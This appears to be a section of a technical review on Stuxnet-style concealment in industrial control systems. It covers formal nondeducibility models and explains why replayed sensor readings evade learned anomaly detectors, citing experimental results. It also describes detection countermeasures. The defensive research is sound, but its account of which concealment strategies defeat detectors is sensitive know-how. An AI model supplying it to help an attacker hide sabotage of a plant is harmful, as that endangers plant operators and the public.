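Howser and McMillin (2014), in *A Modal Model of Stuxnet Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, used formal logic to analyse how an attack like Stuxnet stays hidden. Howser (2014) gives the proofs in *Multiple security domain nondeducibility in cyber-physical systems*. He starts from nondeducibility, an idea from research on keeping secrets. A fact is nondeducible for an observer who cannot work out from the available information whether it is true. Designers normally want to keep outsiders from deducing secrets, but a Stuxnet-type attack keeps the plant's own operators from deducing its true state.

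Howser takes the statement φ, "the centrifuge is spinning within the desired range". Either φ or its opposite, ¬φ, must be true. In slightly simplified notation, φ is nondeducible for observer i when

(φ xor ¬φ) and (no Vᵢ(φ) exists and no Vᵢ(¬φ) exists)

where Vᵢ is a way for observer i to determine correctly whether a statement is true. A display that always shows a normal speed does not qualify, since it shows the same thing whatever the centrifuge is doing.

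The model describes a chain of reports that runs from the sensor to the malware, then to the PLC, the monitoring station and the operator. It applies the words "belief" and "trust" to equipment as well as to people. One rule governs every link:

Bᵢ Iᵢⱼ φ and Tᵢⱼ φ → Bᵢ φ

If agent i believes that agent j has reported a statement φ, and i trusts j's report, then i believes φ. During the attack, the sensor correctly reports ¬φ, but the malware passes φ to the PLC. The PLC treats the report as if it had come straight from the sensor, so it applies the rule correctly but comes to believe φ, which is false. The monitoring station and the operator then do the same.

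Howser proves that the speed is deducible throughout the system before the attack, even while the malware is recording readings. He adds that the recording causes a small delay, which close monitoring of message times might reveal. Once the attack begins, the speed remains deducible at the centrifuge but becomes nondeducible for the PLC, the monitoring station and the operator. He considers any search for internal inconsistencies "doomed" because the malware replays valid readings. That is slightly too strong, as the example of a changed command shows, but it holds as long as the recording fits the current commands and covers everything the observer can check.

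Direct access to the physical reading defeats the attack because the observer can then determine φ without going through the malware. However, someone must first doubt the normal report enough to check the other instrument. At Natanz, the grey dots on the protection display were too common to give operators much reason to distrust the speed readings. Howser suggests a speedometer on the centrifuge that closes a hard-wired circuit and sets off a siren and a flashing red light, which would alert operators without their having to become suspicious first.

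The proofs rest on strong assumptions: the malware controls the only path from the sensor, it always reports a normal speed, and everything downstream trusts its reports. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions. The model is useful mainly because it makes them explicit, which shows that a defender can add another path or reduce the trust placed in the existing one.

Howser overreaches when he extends the result to an outside observer. He states elsewhere in the same chapter that the actions of a physical system are hard to hide from outside observation, and he omits the proof for this case because it supposedly follows the same pattern. Anyone in the cascade hall who could hear the rotors slow down would have had evidence that did not pass through the malware. In a later article, *Using Information-Flow Methods to Analyze the Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Howser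 and McMillin (2017) treat a disrupted flow of information as a sign of an integrity vulnerability and argue that a security model should cover disrupted flows as well as leaks.

### The plant in the models

Both analyses focus on rotor speed and mix Stuxnet's two attacks together. In Howser's model, the PLC receives false speed readings and keeps controlling the centrifuge. In Stuxnet itself, only the protection system's program ran on recorded inputs, and this happened during the valve attack. This mistake doesn't invalidate Howser's proofs, because they use no facts about speed. Every step still works if φ is changed to "the gas pressure is within its normal range".

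The simplification weakens Nourian and Madnick's analysis more, since that analysis is meant to show where the plant lacked control. They model three lower controllers, for speed, enrichment and sensor data, but leave out the protection system as a separate controller and the small pressure controllers that operated the exhaust valves. They therefore miss the de-calibration of pressure sensors that Langner inferred. They also describe the whole system as blind, although the protection system could still detect vibration during the speed attack. Drawing the drive and protection systems separately would have shown the designer an existing source of true feedback. Langner and Symantec both published detailed accounts of the valve attack in 2013, but neither version of the paper cites them.

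The analysis's constraints are general enough to hold despite its errors. For example, "Controllers must receive the correct results" applies to pressure as much as to speed. But a designer would need a more accurate diagram to decide which readings to protect and where to place a verifier.

The drawing also shows no one above the operator. CAST lets an analyst include managers and regulators. *Cyber Safety* (Van Eikema Hommes, Salim and colleagues, 2015) did this for the American retailer TJX, which lost payment-card data to hackers, and traced part of the problem to managers postponing an encryption upgrade. A comparable study of Natanz would have to explain why Iran accepted so many centrifuge failures as normal, and why its computer emergency response team did no testing of its own in 2010.

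### Hindsight and independent comparison

Nourian and Madnick knew how the attack had worked before they began. They state that they derived their list of threats partly from those Stuxnet posed, so the list's match with Stuxnet is unsurprising. This weakens their claim that CAST could have identified the problem at the design stage. In the journal version, they acknowledge that the work was "primarily a post event analysis", and point out that the list includes delayed reporting, which Stuxnet did not use.

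Delayed reporting is weak evidence of foresight, because late feedback is a standard flaw that any STAMP analyst looks for. Incorrect feedback is another, and Leveson and Thomas list both among the four ways a process model can fail to match reality. An analyst working through those four before the attack would have had to consider false readings without knowing anything about Stuxnet.

STPA-Sec, Young and Leveson's method, strengthens this reply because it does not start from a known attack. In Stuxnet's speed attack, for example, the loss is a broken centrifuge, and the constraint is that the rotor must never exceed a safe speed. An unsafe control action would be a command to speed up when the rotor is already at its limit. A controller might give that command because its estimate of the rotor's speed is too low, so the analyst asks how the speed reading could be wrong. A designer could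 then add a mechanical speed limiter or a separate gauge without needing to know whether the cause was a faulty sensor or malware.

This shows that a design team could have asked the question in advance, but not that it would have answered it well. Nourian and Madnick knew about the replay and still proposed a simulation check that a replay can pass. A more convincing test would be to have analysts apply STPA-Sec to a plant without knowing of any attack on it. In 2015, Van Eikema Hommes and colleagues listed using STPA before an attack as a direction for future research, and reported that their consortium had begun a project with power-grid operators in the United States, Dubai and Singapore.

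The Stuxnet analysis also lacks a comparison with independent work using another method. For TJX, Van Eikema Hommes and colleagues compared their CAST results with those of official investigations by the Canadian privacy commission and the US Federal Trade Commission. Their table lists eight recommendations. CAST produced all eight, the Canadian investigation produced two, and the US investigation produced one and a near match for another. But Van Eikema Hommes and colleagues were advocates of CAST, and the table omits anything the investigators found and CAST missed, because every row is a recommendation that CAST had made.

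Howser and McMillin's work is the closest to an independent comparison for Stuxnet. They used a different method from Nourian and Madnick and reached a similar diagnosis, that the plant relied on reports it had no separate means of checking. This agreement is some evidence for the diagnosis, although both pairs of researchers relied on published accounts of the attack and made similar simplifications. To remedy the problem, Nourian and Madnick focus mainly on authenticating messages and verifying results, while Howser proposes a physical instrument wired directly to an alarm. Only Howser's proposal explicitly gives the operator a reading that does not pass through the compromised equipment.

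## Why a replay looks normal to a learned detector

A learned detector, like the verifier that Nourian and Madnick proposed, can miss a replay because the recorded readings match its model's predictions. This can happen no matter how well the model fits the plant.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The detector's score depends only on the data it receives.
2. Engineers set the threshold so that normal windows rarely raise an alarm.
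3. A replayed window is a normal window, because the plant produced it during normal operation.

In a full replay, the attacker replays every signal the detector receives, so the detector raises alarms at its false-alarm rate. If it raises an alarm on 0.1 per cent of normal windows, it does so on about 0.1 per cent of replayed ones, whatever is happening in the plant.

The invented tank detector described earlier had a mean squared error of about 0.0006 on a normal day, well under the threshold of 0.01. If an attacker later drains the tank until the true level and pressure are both 0.30, while replaying the normal readings, the detector still receives a level of 0.80, a pressure of 0.80 and an inflow of 0.50. It computes the same error as before because the true values are not among its inputs.

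Most trained detectors give the same output whenever they receive the same window of readings, so a window that raised no alarm when it was recorded raises none when it is replayed. Recurrent models are a partial exception, because their output also depends on earlier inputs. A larger model or longer training might make the reconstruction more accurate, but equally so for the live readings and the replayed copy. Training on labelled examples of replay would not help either, because the same windows would appear in the training data both as normal operation and as attacks.

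Lowering the threshold raises the alarm rate during a replay, but raises it equally in normal operation. With a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, operators would get alarms on about 2 per cent of replayed windows and could not tell them from everyday false alarms. An attacker can also wait for steady operation before recording, as Stuxnet did. A detector probably raises fewer false alarms then than during start-ups and changes of load, which also count towards its average false-alarm rate. Its alarm rate during a replay could therefore be even lower than that average.

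### The formal statement

Weerakkody, Sinopoli and colleagues (2016), in *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems*, define a detector as a function that turns the available data into one of two verdicts, normal or abnormal. This definition covers learned detectors of any architecture. Let P be the probability distribution of the data in normal operation and Q their distribution during an attack. If P and Q are identical, then for every such function

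Pr(alarm | attack) = Pr(alarm | normal)

Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, express this limit in terms of errors. They add the probability that the detector misses an attack to the probability that it raises a false alarm:

pₑ = Pr(no alarm | attack) + Pr(alarm | normal)

The first term equals one minus the probability of detection, so the sum is 1 or more exactly when the detector raises an alarm no more often during attacks than in normal operation. Random guessing gives a sum of exactly 1. For example, a detector that ignores its data and raises an alarm one time in a hundred misses 99 per cent of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Khazraei and Pajic call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector can bring the sum below 1.

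The usual measure of how far Q differs from P is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(Q‖P) = ∫ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)) dy

where p and q are the densities of the two distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the distributions match. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) proves that an attack is strictly stealthy if and only if this divergence is zero.

Khazraei and Pajic also give a bound on detection when the divergence is small. If the divergence is at most log(1/(1 − ε²)), no detector's probability of detection can exceed its false-alarm probability by more than ε. A divergence of 0.0025 corresponds to an ε of 0.05, so a detector with a false-alarm probability of 1 per cent would detect such an attack at most 6 per cent of the time.

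These results concern all the data the detector uses, including its history, whereas the third premise concerns single windows. A stream can be abnormal even if each window in it is normal. For example, it can jump where the recording begins, repeat itself exactly, or show night-time readings in the morning. A detector can catch a replay only through differences like these.

### Spatial, temporal and statistical consistency

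Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, distinguish three properties that a detector can check:

- Spatial consistency is agreement between different signals at the same moment, as the physics of the process requires. The level in a tank and the pressure at its base should rise together.
- Temporal consistency is agreement of a signal with its own recent past. A large tank cannot lose half its water in a second.
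- Statistical consistency is agreement with a signal's usual statistical properties, such as its mean, its spread and the noise of the particular instrument.

A simple falsification can preserve one of these properties and lose another. If an attacker always reports a sensor's average value, the signal never jumps, but it loses its normal spread. If the attacker instead reports random values with the right average and spread, the signal jumps implausibly from one reading to the next. Both methods tend to break the agreement between signals if the attacker falsifies each signal separately.

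A full replay is much harder for a learned detector to catch. The signals agree with one another because they were recorded at the same time, and each changes plausibly because the process actually changed that way. Some detectors try to identify an instrument by its characteristic noise, but a recording of that instrument contains the same noise. An old recording may still fail a statistical check if the instrument has drifted since it was made.

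Erba and Tippenhauer reviewed nine detectors and found that each covered at least one of the three properties (temporal, spatial and statistical), but some did not cover all three. One analyses each sensor separately, so it cannot detect inconsistencies between sensors. Temporal checks are most useful at the start and end of a replay. Spatial checks can catch signals that the attacker left out, or commands that no longer match the readings. A statistical check over a long enough period can catch noise that repeats exactly.

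Stuxnet's replayed readings may not have been fully consistent across sensors at a given moment. If the pressure values that McDonald and colleagues found stored separately appeared alongside the 21 snapshots, the combined readings never occurred at the same time. Whether a detector could have detected the mismatch depends on how closely the affected signals were related.

### Joins between live and recorded data

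When a replay begins, the first recorded reading may not match the last live one. If the tank's level is 0.80 at that moment and the recording starts at 0.50, the level appears to fall by 0.30 in one second, and a detector that checks temporal consistency can raise an alarm. The same mismatch can occur when the replay ends and live readings return.

The join between live and recorded data appears in a detector's input only briefly. If the detector uses a 60-second window and moves it forward one second at a time, 59 windows contain data from both sides of the join, and every later window contains only recorded data.

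A detector that keeps a running estimate of the plant's state loses the evidence more gradually. Weerakkody and colleagues give an equation for this in a linear system, where the controller acts on the same kind of estimate. In a simplified version for one signal, it becomes

zₖ = z′ₖ − c·aᵏ·d

Here zₖ is the prediction error k steps into the replay, and z′ₖ is the error at the same step of the original recording. The difference between the estimates at the start of the replay and the start of the recording is d, while a and c depend on the plant, the controller and the estimator. If a is 0.9, about 11 per cent of the initial discrepancy remains after 21 steps and 1 per cent after 44. By then the prediction error is nearly the same as it was in the recording, when it was normal.

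If a were greater than 1, the discrepancy would grow instead of fading. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) concludes that a detector based on prediction errors could then catch any long replay. When the discrepancy fades, such a detector's detection rate approaches its false-alarm rate. This result comes from Mo and Sinopoli, and *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) restates it.

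Stuxnet's valve attack probably caused only a small jump in the readings when the replay began. According to McDonald and colleagues, the code waited until the auxiliary valves had held their positions for 300 snapshots before it recorded anything, and it began the replay soon after it finished recording, so the live and recorded readings should have been close. The jump was probably larger when the replay ended, because live readings returned after up to two hours of blocked flow and another ten minutes with most of the auxiliary valves open. McDonald and colleagues describe no step in which the code waited for the process to recover. A detector might have raised an alarm at that point, but too late to prevent the attack.

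### The 21-second loop

The loop also had a join every 21 seconds, where the last snapshot led back to the first. During the longest wait, which lasted 2 hours and 3 minutes (7,380 seconds), the loop repeated about 351 times. Suppose a learned detector had received these readings once a second, used a ten-second window and had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per window.

However long the attack lasted, this detector would receive at most 21 distinct windows made up of replayed data, one for each possible starting point in the loop. Twelve of them lie entirely within the recording, and nine cross the join. Leaving the join aside, and treating all 21 as normal windows, the chance that any of them raises an alarm is at most

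21 × 0.001 = 0.021

or about 2.1 per cent. Once the detector has scored all 21, the rest of the attack adds nothing to the chance of detection. The last ten minutes of replay, which came after the wait, do not change the figure either.

This result is consistent with the claim that alarms during a replay occur at the false-alarm rate. In 7,380 seconds, the detector would raise about seven false alarms on average, whether the readings are live and normal or looped, but the loop changes how the alarms are distributed. Under the loop, there is about a 98 per cent chance that the detector raises no alarm, and about a 2 per cent chance that at least one window exceeds the threshold and raises an alarm on every pass, some 351 times. Two hours without an alarm could therefore be a weak warning sign. But false alarms tend to cluster because consecutive windows overlap, so quiet periods also occur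 in normal operation.

A detector that looks back further could find a much stronger clue by comparing current readings with those from 21 seconds earlier. Suppose that sensor noise gives each reading one of eight equally likely values, independently of the others. The probability that 21 consecutive readings of one signal exactly repeat the previous 21 by chance is

8⁻²¹ ≈ 10⁻¹⁹

One complete repetition would be almost conclusive evidence of a replay, and checking for it takes only 42 seconds of data. A learned detector may not make this check, even if its window is long enough, because its threshold test responds to readings that fit the model badly, and a repetitive signal may fit very well. Engineers would probably have to add the check as a separate rule. It works only on signals with visible noise, since a valve position or a heavily rounded speed reading can stay the same for hours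 in normal operation.

A recording longer than the attack removes the clue, because no part of it plays twice. If the attacker records three hours of data for a two-hour attack, the detector receives thousands of distinct windows instead of 21. It may well raise a few false alarms, but only at its ordinary rate.

The plant's archive might still expose a long recording, because it may hold the original readings that the attacker copied. Weerakkody and colleagues' analysis does not cover this possibility, because their detector has no readings from before the replay. Searching a year of one-second readings for a match takes about 32 million comparisons. With the same eight noise values, the probability of even one chance match on 21 readings across the whole search would be about three in a trillion. The search would fail if the archive kept only averages or never received the original readings,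 or if the attacker slightly altered the recorded values.

### Outdated context and missing signals

Recorded readings can be normal in themselves but wrong for the present moment. Erba and Tippenhauer compare this to replaying old footage from a security camera in a public place. Anyone who can check the current weather or daylight there can see that the footage is not live. In a town's water supply, demand rises in the morning, so a recording made at 3 a.m. shows too little flow for 8 a.m. A detector will still treat that recording as normal unless the time of day is one of its inputs or its window reaches back far enough to show where in the daily pattern the plant should be.

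Commands and set-points, the target values that a controller tries to maintain, provide a more direct check. *Replay Attack Detection Based on Parity Space Method for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) considers both an attacker who replays only the sensor readings and one who also replaces the detector's copy of the commands with old ones. If the current commands still reach the detector, a new command that produces no response can reveal the replay, as in the earlier example of a changed speed request. If the attacker replays the commands too, the detector receives old commands that match the old readings.

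The parity space paper also assumes that, without a replay, the averages of the readings and the way the readings vary together stay constant. This is reasonable for a plant in steady operation, where a recording from one hour fits the next, but much less so for a plant that works in batches or follows daily demand. An attacker at such a plant would need a recording from the matching phase of the process, which gives the defender a better chance of noticing a mismatch.

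In a partial replay, the attacker replays only some of the detector's signals, perhaps because the others pass through a different PLC. In the tank example, suppose the attacker replays the level and inflow but cannot change the pressure reading. The detector receives a level of 0.80, a pressure of 0.30 and an inflow of 0.50. Because level and pressure always moved together in the training data, the model might reconstruct them as 0.60 and 0.50, and the inflow as 0.47. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.04 and 0.0009, and their mean is about 0.027, nearly three times the threshold.

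Erba and colleagues call this a contextual anomaly, a reading that is abnormal only in combination with others. The true pressure of 0.30 might be normal when the tank is nearly empty. An accurate signal would help detection much less if it had little to do with the falsified ones. The number of signals an attacker must replay also varied greatly between detectors in experiments by Erba and colleagues and by Erba and Tippenhauer.

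Designers do not always state that their detector relies on a signal the attacker cannot reach. One of the nine detectors in Erba and Tippenhauer's review was intended for autonomous vehicles, and its designers stated that it needs at least one sensor and actuator pair to report true data. They excluded attacks on all signals at once.

### Frozen values, faults, biases and synthetic data

Replay is one of several ways in which false readings can reach a detector. The others leave different traces.

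| Source of the false readings | What the detector receives | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Earlier genuine readings | Joins, exact repetition, outdated context, signals left out |
| Frozen value | One reading, repeated | Missing noise, no response to changes |
| Sensor fault | Stuck, drifting or erratic readings, often from one instrument | Disagreement with other signals |
| Small bias | Current readings, slightly shifted | Small errors that add up over time |
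| Synthetic data | Readings calculated from a model of the plant | Errors in the model, unrealistic noise |

A frozen value is like a replay that loops a single sample. A check for missing variation would easily detect it on a noisy pressure signal. It is harder to detect on a signal that normally stays constant, such as the rotor speed in Langner's account of the speed attack.

A sensor fault can also produce a frozen value, and the reading alone may not show whether a fault or an attack caused it. The main difference is usually in the other signals. When one level sensor sticks, the pressure sensor beside it still reads correctly, so a detector trained on both has a good chance of detecting the mismatch. An attacker who controls all the sensors can replay their readings together so that they still agree.

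An attacker who adds a small bias to the live reading has to keep it low enough to avoid an alarm. In the tank example, the three squared gaps can add up to 0.03 before their mean reaches the threshold of 0.01. Pressure and inflow account for 0.0013, so the reported level can differ from the model's value by at most about 0.17. Some detectors also add up small errors over time, which makes a lasting bias harder to hide. A full replay has no comparable limit, because the true level can be anything while the detector's error stays at 0.0006. However, a biased reading still falls when the true level falls, whereas a replayed reading does not respond.

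The de-calibration that Langner inferred at Natanz falls between these cases. Like a bias, it acted on live signals, but it would have hidden any rise in pressure, however large.

Synthetic data can avoid some of the weaknesses of a replay. The attacker can start the false readings from the last live reading to avoid a jump, and can make them respond to a new set-point. But this requires a good model of the plant, while a replay requires only a recording. Erba and Tippenhauer cite an earlier attack of this kind, which was designed to deceive human operators and depended on knowing the target's inner workings. If the synthetic data matched the distribution of normal readings exactly, the formal limit would apply to them as it does to a replay.

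### Falsification before and after the controller

An attacker can falsify readings before they reach the controller, or between the controller and the detector. In the first case, both the controller and the detector receive false readings, and the controller may drive the process out of its safe range by responding to them. In the second case, the controller still receives the true readings, so the false ones do not directly affect the process. Erba and Tippenhauer note that an attacker can also attack the actuators directly and use this second kind of falsification to hide the damage.

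Stuxnet's valve attack is an example of the first case, and the playback that Falliere and colleagues described for the speed attack is an example of the second. Erba and colleagues also assume the second case in their experiments, where the attacker changes data on its way from the PLCs to the SCADA system. They add that the attacker could instead compromise the archive server or the computer that runs the detector.

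Where the replay enters the system affects whether the commands agree with the readings. Suppose an attacker drains the tank through a valve that the PLC does not control. If the PLC receives a replayed level of 0.80, it gives much the same commands as it did on the day of the recording, apart from differences caused by timers or other stored values. The monitor then receives commands that match the false level, and the attacker does not have to falsify them. If the PLC instead receives the true, falling level, it opens the inlet valve and keeps it open. The monitor then receives a signal that the valve is open along with a steady level of 0.80, and a spatial check can detect the contradiction unless the attacker replays the valve signals too.

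Where the readings are falsified also determines whether a second copy of the data is useful. Comparing the readings stored in the PLC with those in the SCADA system can reveal a change made between them. This comparison would have revealed nothing during the valve attack at Natanz, because both copies came from the falsified process image.

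## Experiments with replay against learned detectors

If a full replay looks like normal operation, a detector's recall during the replay should fall to about its false-alarm rate. Erba and colleagues tested this on neural networks, and Erba and Tippenhauer tested it on four detectors of other kinds. In both sets of experiments, the PLCs still received the true values.

### Full replay in two water networks

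Erba and colleagues used data from two water distribution systems. BATADAL is a simulated town network created for a detection competition in 2016 and 2017. Its 43 signals, recorded every 15 minutes, cover tank levels, pressures, flows and the status of pumps and valves. The data include a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. WADI is a real test plant in Singapore. The researchers used 82 of its signals, recorded every second, from 14 days of normal operation and two further days with 15 attacks.

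Their main detector was an autoencoder trained only on normal data. To reduce false alarms, it averaged the reconstruction error over 45 minutes for BATADAL and one minute for WADI before comparing it with the threshold. For unconcealed attacks, its recall was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI, with a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent on each.

For the full replay, the researchers replaced every reading during an attack with the reading from the same time of day on an earlier, normal day. For a 50-hour attack, for example, they used readings from 72 hours before. Recall fell to 0 on BATADAL and to 0.07 on WADI. They also tested a recurrent and a convolutional network on BATADAL, and recall fell from 0.63 and 0.67, respectively, to 0.

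The set-up favoured the attacker. Each recording was as long as the attack, so it never had to repeat, and it came from the same time of day. The time of day may have mattered little on BATADAL, because its 43 signals do not include a clock.

The remaining recall of 0.07 on WADI is higher than the false-alarm rate, and Erba and colleagues do not explain why. They also tested a falsification tailored to the detector, and recall again stopped falling at 0.07, no matter how many more signals were altered. The remaining detections may therefore have the same cause in both attacks. The one-minute average may have carried high errors from just before the falsification into its first minute. This would affect recall most in short attacks, and three of the five WADI attacks that the team later repeated on the plant itself lasted four minutes or less.

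### Partial replay

Partial replay often had the opposite effect. Erba and colleagues varied how many BATADAL signals the attacker replayed and measured the recall of all three networks.

| Signals replayed, of 43 | Autoencoder | Recurrent network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
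| 35 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker who replayed 25 signals was much easier to detect than one who concealed nothing. The replayed signals showed a normal day while the live ones showed the attack, and the networks had learned how the two groups should vary together. All three networks showed this effect, so it probably comes more from the relationships between the plant's signals than from the design of any one network.

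A rough count of the pairs that combine a replayed signal with a live one shows why the effect peaks near the middle. Each such pair is a chance for a contradiction. If the attacker replays 25 signals and leaves 18 live, there are 25 × 18 = 450 of these pairs. With 40 replayed and three live, there are only 120. The count is rough because it treats all pairs as equally related, which they are not.

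Replay also removes evidence of the attack itself. The recurrent network's recall was 0.69 with two signals replayed and 0.26 with 40, even though replaying two signals creates only 82 mixed pairs, fewer than replaying 40. Nearly all the true signs of the attack still reached the network when two signals were replayed, but very few did with 40.

Erba and colleagues conclude that replay increases recall whenever the attacker controls less than 95 per cent of the signals, but their figures support a narrower claim. When the attacker replayed 40 of 43 signals (93 per cent), the recurrent and convolutional networks had less than half their original recall. On WADI, recall rose above the original 0.68 only when the attacker replayed between 15 and 60 of the 82 signals, and it peaked at 0.89 with 30. It was 0.49 with two signals and 0.55 with 70 (85 per cent).

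The effect of replay also depends on which signals the attacker controls. In the tests above, the attacker could use well-chosen signals from anywhere in the plant. When the attacker controlled only the signals of a single PLC, which is a realistic case, replay reduced recall from 0.60 to 0.36 on BATADAL but only from 0.68 to 0.64 on WADI. A PLC's signals usually describe one part of the process, so when they are replayed together they still agree with one another, and contradictions appear only where that part connects to its neighbours.

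The tailored falsification needed far fewer signals than replay because it was designed to avoid such contradictions. Falsifying four of WADI's 82 signals this way reduced recall to 0.12, compared with 0.44 when four signals were replayed. The poor performance of partial replay is therefore little reassurance against an attacker who can use other methods.

Even with the same kind of detector, the effect of replay depends on the attack it is hiding. In *On Practical Realization of Evasion Attacks for Industrial Control Systems* (2024), Erba, Murillo and colleagues replayed between one and four of 39 signals in an emulated version of the BATADAL town, again against an autoencoder detector. Replaying a single tank level lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.85 in one attack but raised it from 0.25 to 0.34 in another. In a third attack, replaying four signals raised recall from 0.35 to 0.47.

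In the first case, the reported tank level had gone out of range and triggered alarms, so the replay removed some of the best evidence of the attack. In the other two, the detector was already missing most of the attack, so the replay had less evidence to hide, and it also created new contradictions.

### Four detectors of other kinds

Erba and Tippenhauer tested four detectors: PASAD, which is a subspace method; a detector that mines invariants; an autoregressive predictor, which forecasts a signal from its own recent values; and a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of data. They had the original code for PASAD and the support vector machine but rebuilt the other two from published descriptions. Full replay here means replaying every signal the detector receives, which for two of the detectors is only one signal.

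| Detector | Signals received | Recall without concealment | Recall under full replay | False-alarm rate in the replay test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | One SWaT tank level | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Mined invariants | All 43 from BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Autoregressive predictor | One BATADAL pressure | 0.28 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Support vector machine | Three from a SWaT simulator | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

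These results closely fit the formal argument. Under full replay, the four detectors scored between 1.00 and 1.04 on Khazraei and Pajic's measure, where random guessing scores 1, so their alarms gave no useful information about whether an attack was in progress.

PASAD's accuracy, the share of all time steps it classified correctly, fell only from 0.88 to 0.79, but most of the test data are normal, so a detector can miss nearly every attacked time step and still classify most time steps correctly. PASAD's designers had not published an exact threshold, so Erba and Tippenhauer estimated one from a graph. A different threshold would have changed the figures in the table but could not have separated replayed readings from normal ones.

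Some attacks remained partly visible to PASAD despite the replay. Erba and Tippenhauer think this was probably because the plant was still in an abnormal state when the live readings returned. PASAD processes 5,000 readings at a time (about 83 minutes), so the effects of an attack can stay in its input long afterwards. But those later time steps are labeled normal in the dataset, so alarms during them are scored as false. Such an alarm would still tell an operator that something had happened.

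Replaying four of BATADAL's 43 signals reduced the invariant detector's recall from 0.47 to about 0.01. With the same number of signals replayed on the same simulated network, the autoencoder's recall rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.68.

The result surprised Erba and Tippenhauer because the mined rules were supposed to capture relationships between signals. In a test that froze every signal at its average, recall fell to 0.0005 because the events that some of the rules depend on never appeared. For example, a rule about what follows when a valve opens cannot raise an alarm if the valve never appears to open. Partial replay may have worked in a similar way, by removing the few events that the useful rules depended on. The detector was a reconstruction that did not reproduce the published results on SWaT or WADI, so the original might behave differently.

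The autoregressive predictor received only one pressure signal. Erba and Tippenhauer chose the sensor that revealed the most attacks on its own, eight of the 14. The predictor still lost nearly all its recall when they replayed that signal.

### The detector that resisted partial replay

The support vector machine was the only one of the four to withstand most of the falsifications. Its inputs were three signals and their values 100 time steps later. Its recall stayed at 1.00 under frozen averages and random noise. Recall was still 0.96 when the attacker replayed one of the three signals and 0.77 with two, and only a full replay defeated the detector.

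To find out why the detector was robust, Erba and Tippenhauer retrained it with some of its inputs removed. Without the later values, it missed every attack when all the signals were frozen at their medians. With only one signal and its later value, it missed at least 98 per cent of the attacked data under every falsification they tried. They conclude that the original detector was robust because it checked both agreement between signals and change over time.

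For partial replay, though, checking whether signals agreed with each other seems to have been enough. The version without the later values had a recall of 0.97 with one signal replayed and 0.77 with two, almost the same as the full version. Comparing readings over time mainly helped with frozen values. It did not detect the joins between live and recorded readings, a failure Erba and Tippenhauer attribute to the 100-step gap between the values compared.

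These results come from three signals in a simulator. A real plant has more noise, and an attack may affect largely unrelated signals. Erba and Tippenhauer (2022) later extended the work to six detectors in *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* and found them generally susceptible to simple falsifications that required no knowledge of the plant or the detector.

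### Fingerprints in sensor noise

A different approach is to check which instrument produced a reading. Small manufacturing differences give each sensor its own pattern of noise, and Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017), in *NoiSense*, trained a support vector machine to recognise it. They tested 44 sensors of six types, 23 of them inexpensive ultrasonic level sensors and 21 installed in water treatment and distribution test plants. The classifier identified the correct sensor 90 to 97 per cent of the time.

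This kind of fingerprint can reveal that someone has replaced a sensor, swapped two sensors or substituted invented values. It can also reveal a frozen reading, which has no noise. This is useful because Ahmed and colleagues report that some control systems raise no alarm by default when someone cuts the wire from a sensor to its controller.

Ahmed and colleagues concede that a replay passes the test because the recording contains the right sensor's noise. The fingerprint identifies which sensor took a reading, but not when. They also concede that an attacker who had learned the noise pattern could add it to false values. For such attackers they propose an extension in which the system issues a challenge and checks the readings for the correct response.

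Fingerprinting may also be harder in a working plant. Ahmed and colleagues collected the level-sensor data while the water was still, because sloshing adds variation that is difficult to separate from the sensor's own noise.

### What benchmark scores measure

Researchers often use SWaT to compare detectors, but its scores are little evidence of how well a detector handles replay. Erba, Murillo and colleagues compared public datasets and listed no concealment in SWaT or WADI. Some SWaT attacks do falsify readings, such as the slowly falling water level described earlier. But that attack used the false reading to mislead the PLC, and other live signals could still show the effects on the plant.

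A detector with a high score on SWaT can recognise attacks whose effects appear somewhere in its data, but a full replay hides those effects completely. In the experiments, a detector's recall on unconcealed attacks was a poor guide to its recall under full replay. Without concealment, recall ranged from 0.28 for the autoregressive predictor to 1.00 for the support vector machine. Under full replay, every detector in the two sets of experiments had a recall between 0 and 0.07, and the support vector machine's recall fell to 0.

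The concealed attacks in BATADAL hide some signals by replay and others with polylines, which are values drawn as connected straight lines. The attacker is assumed to be able to falsify only part of the data, so the competition tested partial replay. A good result is evidence that a detector can find contradictions between live and replayed signals, but not that it can detect a full replay. The overall score also combines different kinds of concealment, so judging a detector's performance on replay would require the results for each attack.

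BATADAL now exists in more than one version. Erba and colleagues re-created the attacks without the original falsifications so they could add their own concealment, and Erba and Tippenhauer used this new version. Two detectors' BATADAL scores may therefore come from different tests, one with concealment and one without.

Erba and Tippenhauer recommend adding falsified readings to the existing datasets. This would be an improvement, but such tests can overstate what an attacker can do, because editing a recorded dataset assumes an attacker who can read and change any signal in the plant instantly and without errors. Erba, Murillo and colleagues built their emulated network partly to test this assumption. Evaluations would be more informative if they reported results for attacks with no concealment, attacks with one PLC's signals replayed, and attacks with every signal replayed. They could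 also report alarms just after an attack separately.

### Newer designs

The measurements described here date from 2017 to 2024, so they do not include the detectors published in 2026, such as *IstGPT*, which uses a language model and a graph of the plant's signals. Newer designs might well do better against partial replay, because a model that learns more relationships between signals has more chances to detect a contradiction. The difference between the autoencoder and the mined invariants when four signals were replayed shows how much the design can matter.

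For full replay, however, newer models are subject to the same formal limit as older ones. They could do better only by using the traces that a replay leaves over time, which would favor a design that takes in several hours of data at once.

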